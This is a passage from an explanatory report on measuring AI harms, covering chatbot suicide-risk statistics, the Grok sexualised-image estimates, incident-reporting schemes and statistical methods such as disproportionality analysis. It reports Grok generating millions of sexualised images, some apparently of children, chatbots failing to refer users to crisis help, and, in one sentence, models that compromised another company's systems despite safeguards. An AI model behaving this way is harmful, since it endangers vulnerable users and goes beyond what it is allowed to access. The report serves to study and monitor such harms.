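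They are also closer to a measure of exposure than of harm, because they count the occasions on which a bad answer could hurt someone. OpenAI reported only a relative change in the quality of answers in real use. After its updates, answers about self-harm and suicide fell short of its standards 65% less often, which could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI did publish absolute scores from tests, in which 91% of the new model's answers met the standard, up from 77%, but it chose hard cases and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Mengesha and colleagues still had to use test results of this kind to estimate the trend from 2024 to 2025. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who judged the answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

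OpenAI has since published more about use than about harm. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations and gave a new total of 900 million weekly users, but no new rates of distress. In October 2026 the company released its first report on teenagers. Teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. OpenAI presents this as evidence that its measures work, but the evidence is weak without a comparison group that saw no reminder, because many chats end within five minutes anyway.

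Google had released no figure for Gemini comparable to the 0.15% by May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

### Analysing logs without reading them

Providers can study conversations without having staff read them. In a typical design, a language model summarises each conversation without names or other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title for each group. The system discards groups with too few users, and analysts see only the remaining titles and totals. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024.

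Grouping summaries of conversations can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to look for, such as thousands of people asking for help with the same dangerous diet. It is less effective at detecting rare harms. If the minimum group size is 50 users, a problem that affects 30 won't appear, however serious it is. A summary can also omit the important detail. If the model reduces a veiled reference to an overdose to "question about painkillers", the conversation ends up in a harmless group. A company's logs also don't record what a person did after closing the chat, or what they told another company's chatbot.

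Checking the classifier by hand also conflicts with privacy, because somebody has to read conversations to find out how often it is wrong. A provider could limit the reading to a few reviewers, or to conversations from users who have agreed to it, although people who agree may differ from those who don't.

Aggregated data are better suited to estimating exposure. OpenAI's Signals series tracks how much people use ChatGPT, and for what, over time and by age and region. The age groups rely on the ages users report, so a teenager who signs up as an adult is counted as an adult.

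### Surveys and test accounts

Outsiders can survey people directly. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of American adults under 50 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support, and a spring 2025 survey in which 12% of teenagers used AI companions for emotional support. Surveys cover every company's products at once, and researchers can ask what happened after the conversation. But people may not recognise or admit a harm, and those hurt worst are the least likely to answer. Survey samples are also too small to capture many rare cases. If 0.15% of people had a particular experience, a survey of 2,000 would include about three of them.

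Researchers can also pose as users. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports a test with more than 4,000 prompts, before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and takes some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates. ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. Testers also explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, and no parent account received an alert. If there were 13 accounts, and each was an independent trial, a true alert rate above 21% would have produced at least one alert more than 95% of the time.

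According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that a link between accounts can take hours to activate, and that most of the tests may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. OpenAI could probably settle this from its logs.

Test accounts show only how a product responds to a situation, and OpenAI's figures show only how often the situation arises. Multiplying the two rates would be a mistake because the testers wrote their own prompts rather than sampling them from real conversations.

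### The estimates of sexualised images made with Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on X that answers requests in public. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs. Requests surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for the New York Times. Because the images were public, researchers could sample them without xAI's help.

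The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images. It classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, the total would be about three million sexualised images. Other studies, including *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) and *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), used different samples and definitions.

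| Estimate | Period | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | A person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | A sexualised image of a woman | At least 41% |
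| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image | A sexualised image of a real person, made on request and without consent | About 3% |

All four used AI models to classify the images and people to check some of the results. Sampling error is a minor problem for the headline figure, since chance would typically move CCDH's 65% by less than one percentage point, or about 30,000 images. It matters more for images of children. CCDH found 101 that probably showed a child, which implies about 23,000 in total, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. A false positive rate of only 0.25% would have produced 50 of the 101. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH did review images manually, which should have removed some of these errors.

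The definitions matter more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its estimate doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from images Grok generated from text. CCDH also counted ordinary swimwear as sexualised. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, broadly defined. The number made without someone's consent is unknown, so MLex's headline overstates the evidence by using the word "deepfakes".

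Fontana and colleagues came closer to measuring abuse. Their model flagged 2,643 conversations, or 5.3%, but human reviewers rejected more than four in ten of them, leaving about 1,500. By the time of this study, X had limited image generation to paying users and barred requests for real people in revealing clothing. But the study also used a much narrower definition than the earlier one and counted conversations instead of images, so the drop from 65% to 3% does not measure the effect of X's new rules.

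Deletions are another source of error. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the images for a further 1,436 conversations, almost as many as they confirmed as abusive. If all of those had been abusive, the rate would have been 5.7%. Collecting samples sooner reduces this error. By 15 January, only 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget, so a sample taken that day would have missed most of them. None of the four estimates covers Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

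### When the company defines the event and holds the data

The Grok researchers could choose their own definitions, and readers can compare the results. With private conversations, the company decides what counts as a sign of suicidal planning, sets the classifier's threshold, draws the sample and chooses whether to publish. It also has a commercial interest in a low number. This can cause problems even if everyone acts in good faith. OpenAI says its tools change over time and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. If it reported 0.10% next year, outsiders could not tell whether fewer users were in distress, the definition had become narrower or the classifier had produced fewer false alarms.

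Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists basic facts that outsiders lack, including how many parents and teenagers have linked their accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one. Outsiders can also lose access to public data. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into such images by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when the Grok estimates appeared, according to Conger and colleagues.

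A company could ease the problem without publishing any conversations. It could release its definitions and let independent clinicians label a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations under a confidentiality agreement. If it also published how many in each group the clinicians judged to be real cases, anyone could redo the correction. When it changed a definition, it could report the rate under both versions for a few months.

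## Collecting incident reports

A company can measure how often a harm occurs only after someone has recognised it as a harm. The people affected are often the first to report it, as when users complained about Claude in August 2025. To collect such reports from the triage hospitals, someone has to decide which events count, who may report them, what to ask, how to check and merge the answers, and who may read them.

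### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative runs, accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a narrower definition. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set it out. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

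- injury or damage to someone's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard in the OECD's terms. The two definitions sort events at the triage hospitals differently:

| Event | AIID | OECD |
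|---|---|---|
| The model ranks a woman with a bleed in the brain as able to wait, and she loses her speech | Incident | Incident |
| A nurse overrules the ranking in time | Incident | Hazard |
| A family blames the model for a death, and nobody has investigated | Incident | Incident only if the model contributed |
| An engineer realises that nobody has tested the model on the new codes | Probably not an incident | Hazard |

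Accepting allegations lets AIID record a case years before a court settles it, but some of the AI systems it lists will turn out not to have caused the alleged harm. The OECD's definition of an incident does not include allegations, although its monitor relies on news stories, which also report them.

Other definitions of an incident differ more. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AIAAIC Repository, another public database, covers sudden events that become public. It would exclude the 4,800 extra patients a year who wait too long, because that harm is neither sudden nor public. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) doesn't require harm. Before releasing a model, a provider would have to explain why the model does not threaten national security, and then report any event that weakened a claim in that explanation. These reports could reveal a failed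 safeguard before anyone gets hurt, but a provider that made vague claims would have little to report.

### The dispute over near misses

In *AI Incidents*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2025) argue that companies should have to report near misses as well as harm. Their example is a driverless car that runs a stop sign and avoids a crash only because nobody else happens to be at the junction. Other near misses show which safeguard worked. They would make reporting voluntary for hazards, meaning unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event.

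Near misses are also much more common than harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm.

At that ratio, if ten triage patients a month suffered serious harm across the 200 hospitals, there would be 3,000 near misses. If a fault then raised both numbers by a tenth, an analyst couldn't distinguish the one extra harmed patient from chance, which typically moves a count of ten by about three. But the 300 extra near misses would stand out, because chance typically moves a count of 3,000 by only about 55.

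The main objection is the staff time needed for review. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each report, 3,000 reports would take 750 hours a month, or about five full-time staff. The statistical advantage also depends on people reporting a steady share of near misses, which a reporting drive can change. It is also unclear what counts as a near miss, since nurses often overrule the model and few would call every disagreement a near miss.

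Most industries that collect near misses make reporting voluntary, and Wei and Heim find broad agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting one. For the triage model, it seems sensible to require reports of serious harm and have the software log every overruled ranking. Staff would then write an account only when a case surprised them.

### Who may report

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory reporting by organisations, voluntary reporting by individuals and groups, and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs.

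A legal duty to report incidents produces reports that few companies would volunteer. Device manufacturers must report to the FDA's MedWatch system, and they supply 90% of its reports, by one estimate that Wei and Heim cite. A duty can also make companies more careful. When US states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by about 10%. But companies exploit loose wording. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

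A company can report only the incidents it hears about. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A triage patient would probably complain to the hospital, so an authority that only put a form on its own website would miss most cases. Some AI developers also make complaining difficult. Sidhu and colleagues found explicit reporting channels in six of the 11 developers' published safety frameworks they reviewed. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, often cannot see how people use it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore want reports from the whole chain of companies that deploy a model.

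Letting everyone report brings in duplicates and ordinary product complaints, and members of the public often lack the technical details. But in an emergency-department study that Wei and Heim cite, patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified some of the new incidents, though staff identified most.

Records of failures in cloud services also support collecting reports from people. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, raised 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. Users were often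 the ones to notice bad answers, which a server can return without an error message.

False alarms were also more common among the AI incidents raised by monitors (11.0%) than among those raised by people (6.6%). But staff had to pass 14.3% of the human reports on to another team, compared with about 9% of the automatic ones, partly because a monitor's alert identifies the service at fault.

This study defines an incident as a service failure, so the 38.3% is not the share of AI harms that people discover. Among the severe incidents that the researchers examined closely, only 14.5% involved bad answers or faulty content filters. Most of the rest were slow services and failed deployments, which monitors are good at detecting. The share that only people notice is probably higher for harm to patients, since server logs don't record harms such as a woman losing her speech.

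### What to ask

The OECD, CSET and the European Commission have each drawn up a template for incident reports. The table compares them, using Sidhu and colleagues' description of the Commission's draft.

| | OECD | CSET | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Date of first known occurrence (optional) | Start and end dates | Start, end and detection dates |
| System identity | Name, version and organisation (all optional) | Technical documents on the system, model and data | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions |
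| Cause | A list of possible links, such as direct cause, overreliance and human error | Technical and other factors, listed separately | Open questions at first; root cause in the final report |
| Impact | Severity and type of harm; number affected (optional) | Severity, duration, size of the exposed population and other measures | Severity, mainly for users |

The OECD's template is quick to complete because it requires only seven of its 29 fields: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the reporter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. But a report with only those fields might not show which version of the triage model was running, or whether the incident happened before or after the switch to codes. The OECD lets others make more fields mandatory, and the date and version are the obvious ones to add.

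The Commission's template is best at identifying the product, though its "end date" could mean the day the provider fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Only CSET's template has a field for the size of the exposed population, which an analyst needs to calculate a harm rate. The OECD asks only how broadly the system is deployed, in bands from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries.

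Asking reporters to choose a cause from a list makes reports easy to compare but encourages people who can't know the cause to guess. Open questions avoid this but often get vague replies. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that lets reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown and correct them in later reports. Here is a shortened version for the woman with the bleed in the brain, with a last row added for exposure. The final three columns show who could complete each field.

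| Field | Entry | Patient | Hospital | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 14 March (known) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detection date | 20 March, when a doctor reviewed the case (known) | No | Yes | No |
| What the system did | Ranked a patient with a sudden, severe headache as able to wait | Only if she knows about the software | Yes | The ranking, but not that it was wrong |
| Model version | 4.2 | No | Perhaps | Yes |
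| How the hospital used it | Nurses have chosen the complaint from a list of codes since 1 March | No | Yes | Partly, from the inputs |
| Known limitations | No tests on coded complaints | No | No | Yes |
| Harm | Physical: loss of speech | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number affected | One at this hospital (known); elsewhere unknown | Herself | Its own patients | No |
| Suspected cause | The code "headache" leaves out "sudden" | No | Can suspect it | Can test it by rerunning the model |
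| Patients triaged in March | 1,000 here; 200,000 at all sites | No | Its own | All |

None of them could complete the form alone. Dixon and Frase suggest a shorter form for citizens that covers the event, the system and the circumstances. The patient could fill in most of it, and the receiving body could ask the hospital and the provider for the rest.

### Checking and merging reports

If a patient and her hospital both report the same incident, the two reports belong in one record. If two hospitals report different patients harmed by the same fault, each patient needs a separate record to keep the count of patients correct, and the records need a link to show the common cause. Sidhu and colleagues would give each initial report an identification number for later reports to quote. This helps when the same person writes again, but reviewers can match reports from different people only if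 the reports include the date, place and system.

A single record can also cover thousands of harms. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search AIID for 2025 cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The model found 12 matching records, which by its count covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Six records concerned individual people, three reported safety tests, and three described broader patterns.

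### The public databases

AIID accepts submissions from anyone, ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions, and has people review each case. Most of its material comes from the news. It held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026, according to *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026). AIID hosts several classification schemes, on the grounds that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Of the 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla studied, only 40 had a severity rating under CSET's scheme.

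The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds cases by scanning reputable news outlets in real time. It labels each one by type of harm, severity, industry, country and who was affected. The monitor is faster than human review and also covers hazards, but it depends even more on the press. In 2025 the OECD planned to also accept public submissions, partly to make the data more representative.

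The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from AIID's records rather than collecting its own. It uses two classification schemes. One classifies incidents by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. The other sorts them into seven risk domains and 24 subdomains. Because the databases overlap, adding their totals would count many incidents more than once.

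Mengesha and colleagues warn that news-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few harms that are slow or widely spread. AIID might well include a lawsuit over one triage patient's death, but it would almost certainly miss the thousands of extra patients who wait too long each year. Many records also lack the details needed to follow them up. Chincholikar and Chawla excluded 398 of the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 or later because the records named only individuals or generic actors, and another 400 because they could not identify the organisation with enough confidence.

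### What companies tell investors

Chincholikar and Chawla also checked whether companies disclose these incidents themselves. They matched 307 incidents in AIID to 21 companies listed in the United States, and searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that each company filed over the following 12 months. The filings specifically identified four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) and mentioned a legal consequence of three more. They contained only general language about that kind of technology or harm for 278 incidents, and nothing related for 22. To check their search, the researchers read the full filings for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosures.

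The few incidents that appeared tended to involve large costs or legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million for Cruise, its driverless-car business.

The study doesn't show that any company broke the law. US companies generally have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and the researchers rated 215 of the incidents as limited in severity. Even a death may make little difference to the value of a company the size of Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the 307 incidents. Financial disclosure therefore can't replace incident reporting, even if companies comply fully with the disclosure rules.

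### Why people do not report

A hospital that reports the woman's case creates a document that her lawyers could use in court. If the provider reports it, it risks losing customers to a competitor that reports nothing. Wei and Heim identify fear of exposure and reprisal as a main reason individuals stay silent, and the fear persists even in anonymous systems. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's new AI law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports cheaper to file.

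Other people have nothing to fear from reporting but see no point in it. A nurse who files three reports and never hears back is unlikely to file a fourth. Many don't know there is anything to report. The patient may not know that software ranked her, and the nurse may blame a busy night. Developers can miss incidents too. Matias and Zhang describe a security evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's safeguards did not prevent its models from compromising another AI company's systems. Developers then found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

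Who can read a report affects how many people are willing to file one. In an open system, the reporter's name is visible. In a confidential one, only the receiving body knows it, and in an anonymous one nobody does. Anonymity protects reporters best, but it prevents investigators from asking follow-up questions, such as what the patient's first symptoms were. Confidentiality allows such questions if people trust the receiving body, which is harder when that body can fine them. The receiving body could publish accounts so that other hospitals can learn from them, leaving out names and details that would help someone attack a system.

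### How aviation gets people to report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected confidential reports in the United States since 1975, and by 2023 it had received more than two million. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA rather than to the airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and NASA removes details that identify the people reporting. The regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. This protection excludes accidents and crimes, so the system mostly collects reports of near misses and hazards, while airlines have to report accidents separately. The system regularly sends out warnings about hazards, which shows people that their reports have an effect.

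Copying the design of aviation's reporting system doesn't guarantee that companies will take part. American railways have a similar system, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim found that only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Aviation's regulator involved the industry early in designing its system and runs some of its other reporting programmes jointly with trade unions.

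AI lacks several of these conditions. AI companies compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no unions. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the United States also had no national AI incident database as of December 2025, when the non-profit Future Society called for one.

Protection from punishment is also less useful to most people who use AI. An aviation regulator can suspend a pilot's licence, so it can also protect a pilot who reports a mistake. A triage nurse is more likely to fear an employer or a lawsuit, and an AI authority has no power over either.

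Aviation is also a single industry whose workers share training and vocabulary, whereas everyone from nurses to programmers uses general-purpose AI. A confidential reporting system just for AI in hospitals would be closer to the aviation model, because hospital staff already report other kinds of safety incidents, and hospitals could agree in advance not to discipline anyone for an honest report.

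## Estimating risk from incident reports

Even a confidential system that hospital staff trusted would give analysts only a count of reports, and that count mixes three things:

reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of harms that someone reports. The triage hospitals see 200,000 patients a month. At 22 missed patients per thousand, that makes 4,400 missed patients, and one report for every 20 of them gives 220 reports a month.

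Suppose reports double over a year in which use triples. What happened to the harm rate depends on what happened to the reporting rate:

| Reporting rate | Calculation | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2 / 3 = 0.67 | Falls by a third |
| Doubles | 2 / (3 × 2) = 0.33 | Falls by two-thirds |
| Halves | 2 / (3 × 0.5) = 1.33 | Rises by a third |

The reporting rate is usually the hardest of the three to find. For medical devices, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys of health professionals and finds that 45% had encountered a problem and 17% had ever reported one. Dividing the second figure by the first doesn't give the reporting rate, because the two come from different sets of studies and count people, not events. A nurse who saw ten malfunctions and reported one counts as someone who has reported. The share of events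 that lead to a report is therefore probably well below 17/45, or 38%.

The reporting rate also differs greatly between kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between an incident and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and tell others. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If 90% of incidents pass each step, 53% reach the database, but if half pass each step, fewer than 2% do. A fatal crash of a driverless car might resemble the first case, and a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English might resemble the second. If both harmed the same number of people equally badly, the database would contain 34 times as many records of the crashes as of the credit-scoring harms.

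Comparing two periods is safer than estimating a total, because a constant reporting rate cancels out. But a scandal in the news can change the reporting rate within days.

### Comparing the mix of reports

Drug regulators have a similar problem. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out that side-effect reports contain no information on people who took a drug and were not harmed. The FDA's database of device problems, MAUDE, does not record how many procedures doctors perform, so *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* warns against using its reports to compare the risks of devices.

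Disproportionality analysis works around the missing number by comparing the mix of reports on one product with the mix on all others. Here is an invented example for a chatbot:

| | Reports of this harm | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other products | 50 | 1,950 | 2,000 |

The harm makes up 30 of the 200 reports on the chatbot (15%) and 50 of the 2,000 reports on everything else (2.5%). Dividing 15% by 2.5% gives a proportional reporting ratio of 6.

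*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual conditions for a signal: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. In the example, chi-square is about 78. If the harm had been as common among the chatbot's reports as in the whole database, there would have been about seven reports of it instead of 30.

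The chatbot could have a ratio of six and still be safer than the other products, because the ratio is also high when a product attracts few other complaints. Suppose people held a million conversations with the chatbot and another million with all the other products combined, and filed 30 reports of the harm about the chatbot and 50 about the rest. If people report both equally readily, the chatbot was the safer choice.

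The ratio can also hide a real problem, an effect pharmacologists call masking. If a billing fault led to 800 unrelated complaints about the chatbot, the same 30 reports would make up only 3% of the chatbot's total, and the ratio would drop to 1.2.

Cutroneo and colleagues describe other biases that would probably affect AI products too. Media attention to one drug can increase reports about it and sometimes about related drugs. Doctors also tend to give some drugs to patients who were already at higher risk of the reported event. Similarly, a chatbot sold as a companion for lonely people might attract more reports of self-harm than a coding assistant, even if it had no effect on anyone's mood.

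The method has a reasonable record for deciding which reports to read first. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) applied it retrospectively to its own database, covering 191 products and 532 side effects that regulators had added to the products' official descriptions, according to EMA's record of the study. PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring* reports that the method could have detected about 54% of the clinically important reactions earlier than routine methods did. But Cutroneo and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations between the method's ratios and actual relative risks in the studies they reviewed. After a surge of papers misread such ratios and caused unjustified alarm, *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) presented a reporting guideline.

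The immediate obstacle to using this method for AI is the data. The method needs many reports that name the product and classify harms consistently, but Chincholikar and Chawla found that many records in AIID don't even identify the organisation.

### Groups that appear too often in the reports

An analyst who knows who uses a system can learn more from the reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. They show that

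relative risk ≥ over-representation / over-reporting

A group's relative risk is its harm rate divided by the average, and it is at least the group's over-representation divided by its over-reporting. Over-representation is the group's share of reports divided by its share of users. Over-reporting is the largest factor by which the group's ratio of reports to harms could exceed the average ratio. In the paper's example, a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users, and no group over-reports by a factor of more than 1.25. The group's risk is therefore at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average.

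At the triage hospitals, patients over 80 might make up 5% of arrivals and 15% of reports, so they are over-represented by a factor of 3. If their families report at most 1.5 times as readily as other families, their risk is at least twice the average. The reports are no evidence of extra risk if their families report three times as readily. The upper limit on over-reporting has to come from a source other than the reports, such as an audit of what share of missed patients in each age group led to a report.

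Dai and colleagues tested their method on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions. It identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had originally revealed them. Because the method can run as reports arrive, it could give an early warning about a group that nobody had thought to monitor. But it needs individual reports tied to one system, so it would not work on a collection of news stories like AIID.

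### The SORT framework

Mengesha and colleagues instead use whatever public sources exist to estimate harm and exposure separately. They begin with a question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe (SORT).

The analyst then looks for the best evidence on harm and on exposure. An official count is best, followed by a combination of indirect sources, followed by expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst declines to give an estimate. The two trends together determine the label:

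| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain or too flat, the result is "unclassifiable". The labels describe only direction, not size.

The main case study is the team's estimate for conversations in which US users seek a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It takes three steps:

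1. From ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who live in the United States, the team estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. It assumed that 0.15% of them have such a conversation each week, OpenAI's published figure for ChatGPT. That gives about 51,000 conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end, or roughly 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
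3. It multiplied these by the share of undesired answers in OpenAI's own tests, which it put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The result is 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Exposure tripled and harm grew by a factor of 1.7, so the harm rate fell from 60% to 33% and the label is "mitigating".

The team gave the label "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, calculated by a program that draws random values for harm and exposure in both years. The program allows the harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of 2 and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. About 82% of the draws come out as "mitigating" and about 14% as "escalating". The method subtracts the second figure from the first and divides the resulting 68% between the two labels in proportion to their shares of the draws. The rest goes to "unclassifiable". Because of this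 adjustment, the weight is not the probability that the label is right.

The factors of 2 and 1.5 are rough guesses. The program also draws harm and exposure independently, although the team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad answers. An error in the number of conversations would change both by the same proportion and leave the harm rate unchanged. Drawing them independently therefore makes the fall in the harm rate look less certain than the method's assumptions imply.

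Those assumptions are the bigger worry. OpenAI published the 0.15% in October 2025, and nobody knows whether it also held in early 2024, when far fewer people used chatbots. If the 2024 share was 0.30%, there were 8 million such conversations that year and 4.8 million harmful ones, so total harm fell in 2025. If it was 0.05%, total harm grew fivefold. The harm rate is the same in either case, because the number of conversations cancels out.

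The fall in the harm rate therefore depends entirely on OpenAI's evaluations. These used deliberately difficult conversations, so 60% is probably far too high for ordinary use. Such an overestimate would not affect the trend if ordinary answers improved in the same proportion as test answers, but there is no public evidence on whether they did. OpenAI also published no such results for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is an assumption.

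The estimate then applies OpenAI's results to every other company's chatbot. If other companies handled 40% of the conversations in 2025 and their chatbots did not improve, the overall harm rate that year would be 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 60%, or about 44%. It would still have fallen from 60%, so the label seems fairly robust to this assumption, although it could hide a rising harm rate among teenagers or on companion apps. Character.AI, the largest of the apps that let users talk to invented characters, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users over the same period.

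Comparing yearly totals also hides the recent fall in harm. The total grew by a factor of 1.7 because use was growing quickly before the models improved in August. With the team's own inputs, harm had fallen to about 29,000 harmful conversations a week by December 2025, close to the 31,000 a week in January 2024.

News-based databases were of little help with this question. The OECD's monitor returned eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the team removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, the remaining entries described one person harmed for 2024 and four for 2025. Both the entry counts and the victim counts are a poor basis for estimating risk across millions of private conversations.

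SORT works better where official data exist. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes of self-driving vehicles, and Mengesha and colleagues combined these reports with industry estimates of miles driven:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

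The mileage for 2025 is uncertain because the team extrapolated it from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator, whose market share might be 49% or 68%. If Waymo's share is 68%, the total would be about 137 million miles and the rate about 7.5 crashes per million miles, still lower than in 2024. The team gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. Some crashes have more than one report, but that affects the trend only if the share of duplicates changed.

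### Phases borrowed from public health

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, gave up on estimating exact rates. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had to act on incomplete case counts, and they did so by judging which phase an outbreak had reached. The paper, which shares three authors with the SORT paper, proposes six phases for each type of AI incident:

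1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has reported an incident, though some may have happened.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
5. Endemic, mitigated: incidents continue, but they are less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare, mitigated: incidents are few and minor because controls work.

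An authority might merely keep watch during the first two phases and send investigators during the third and fourth.

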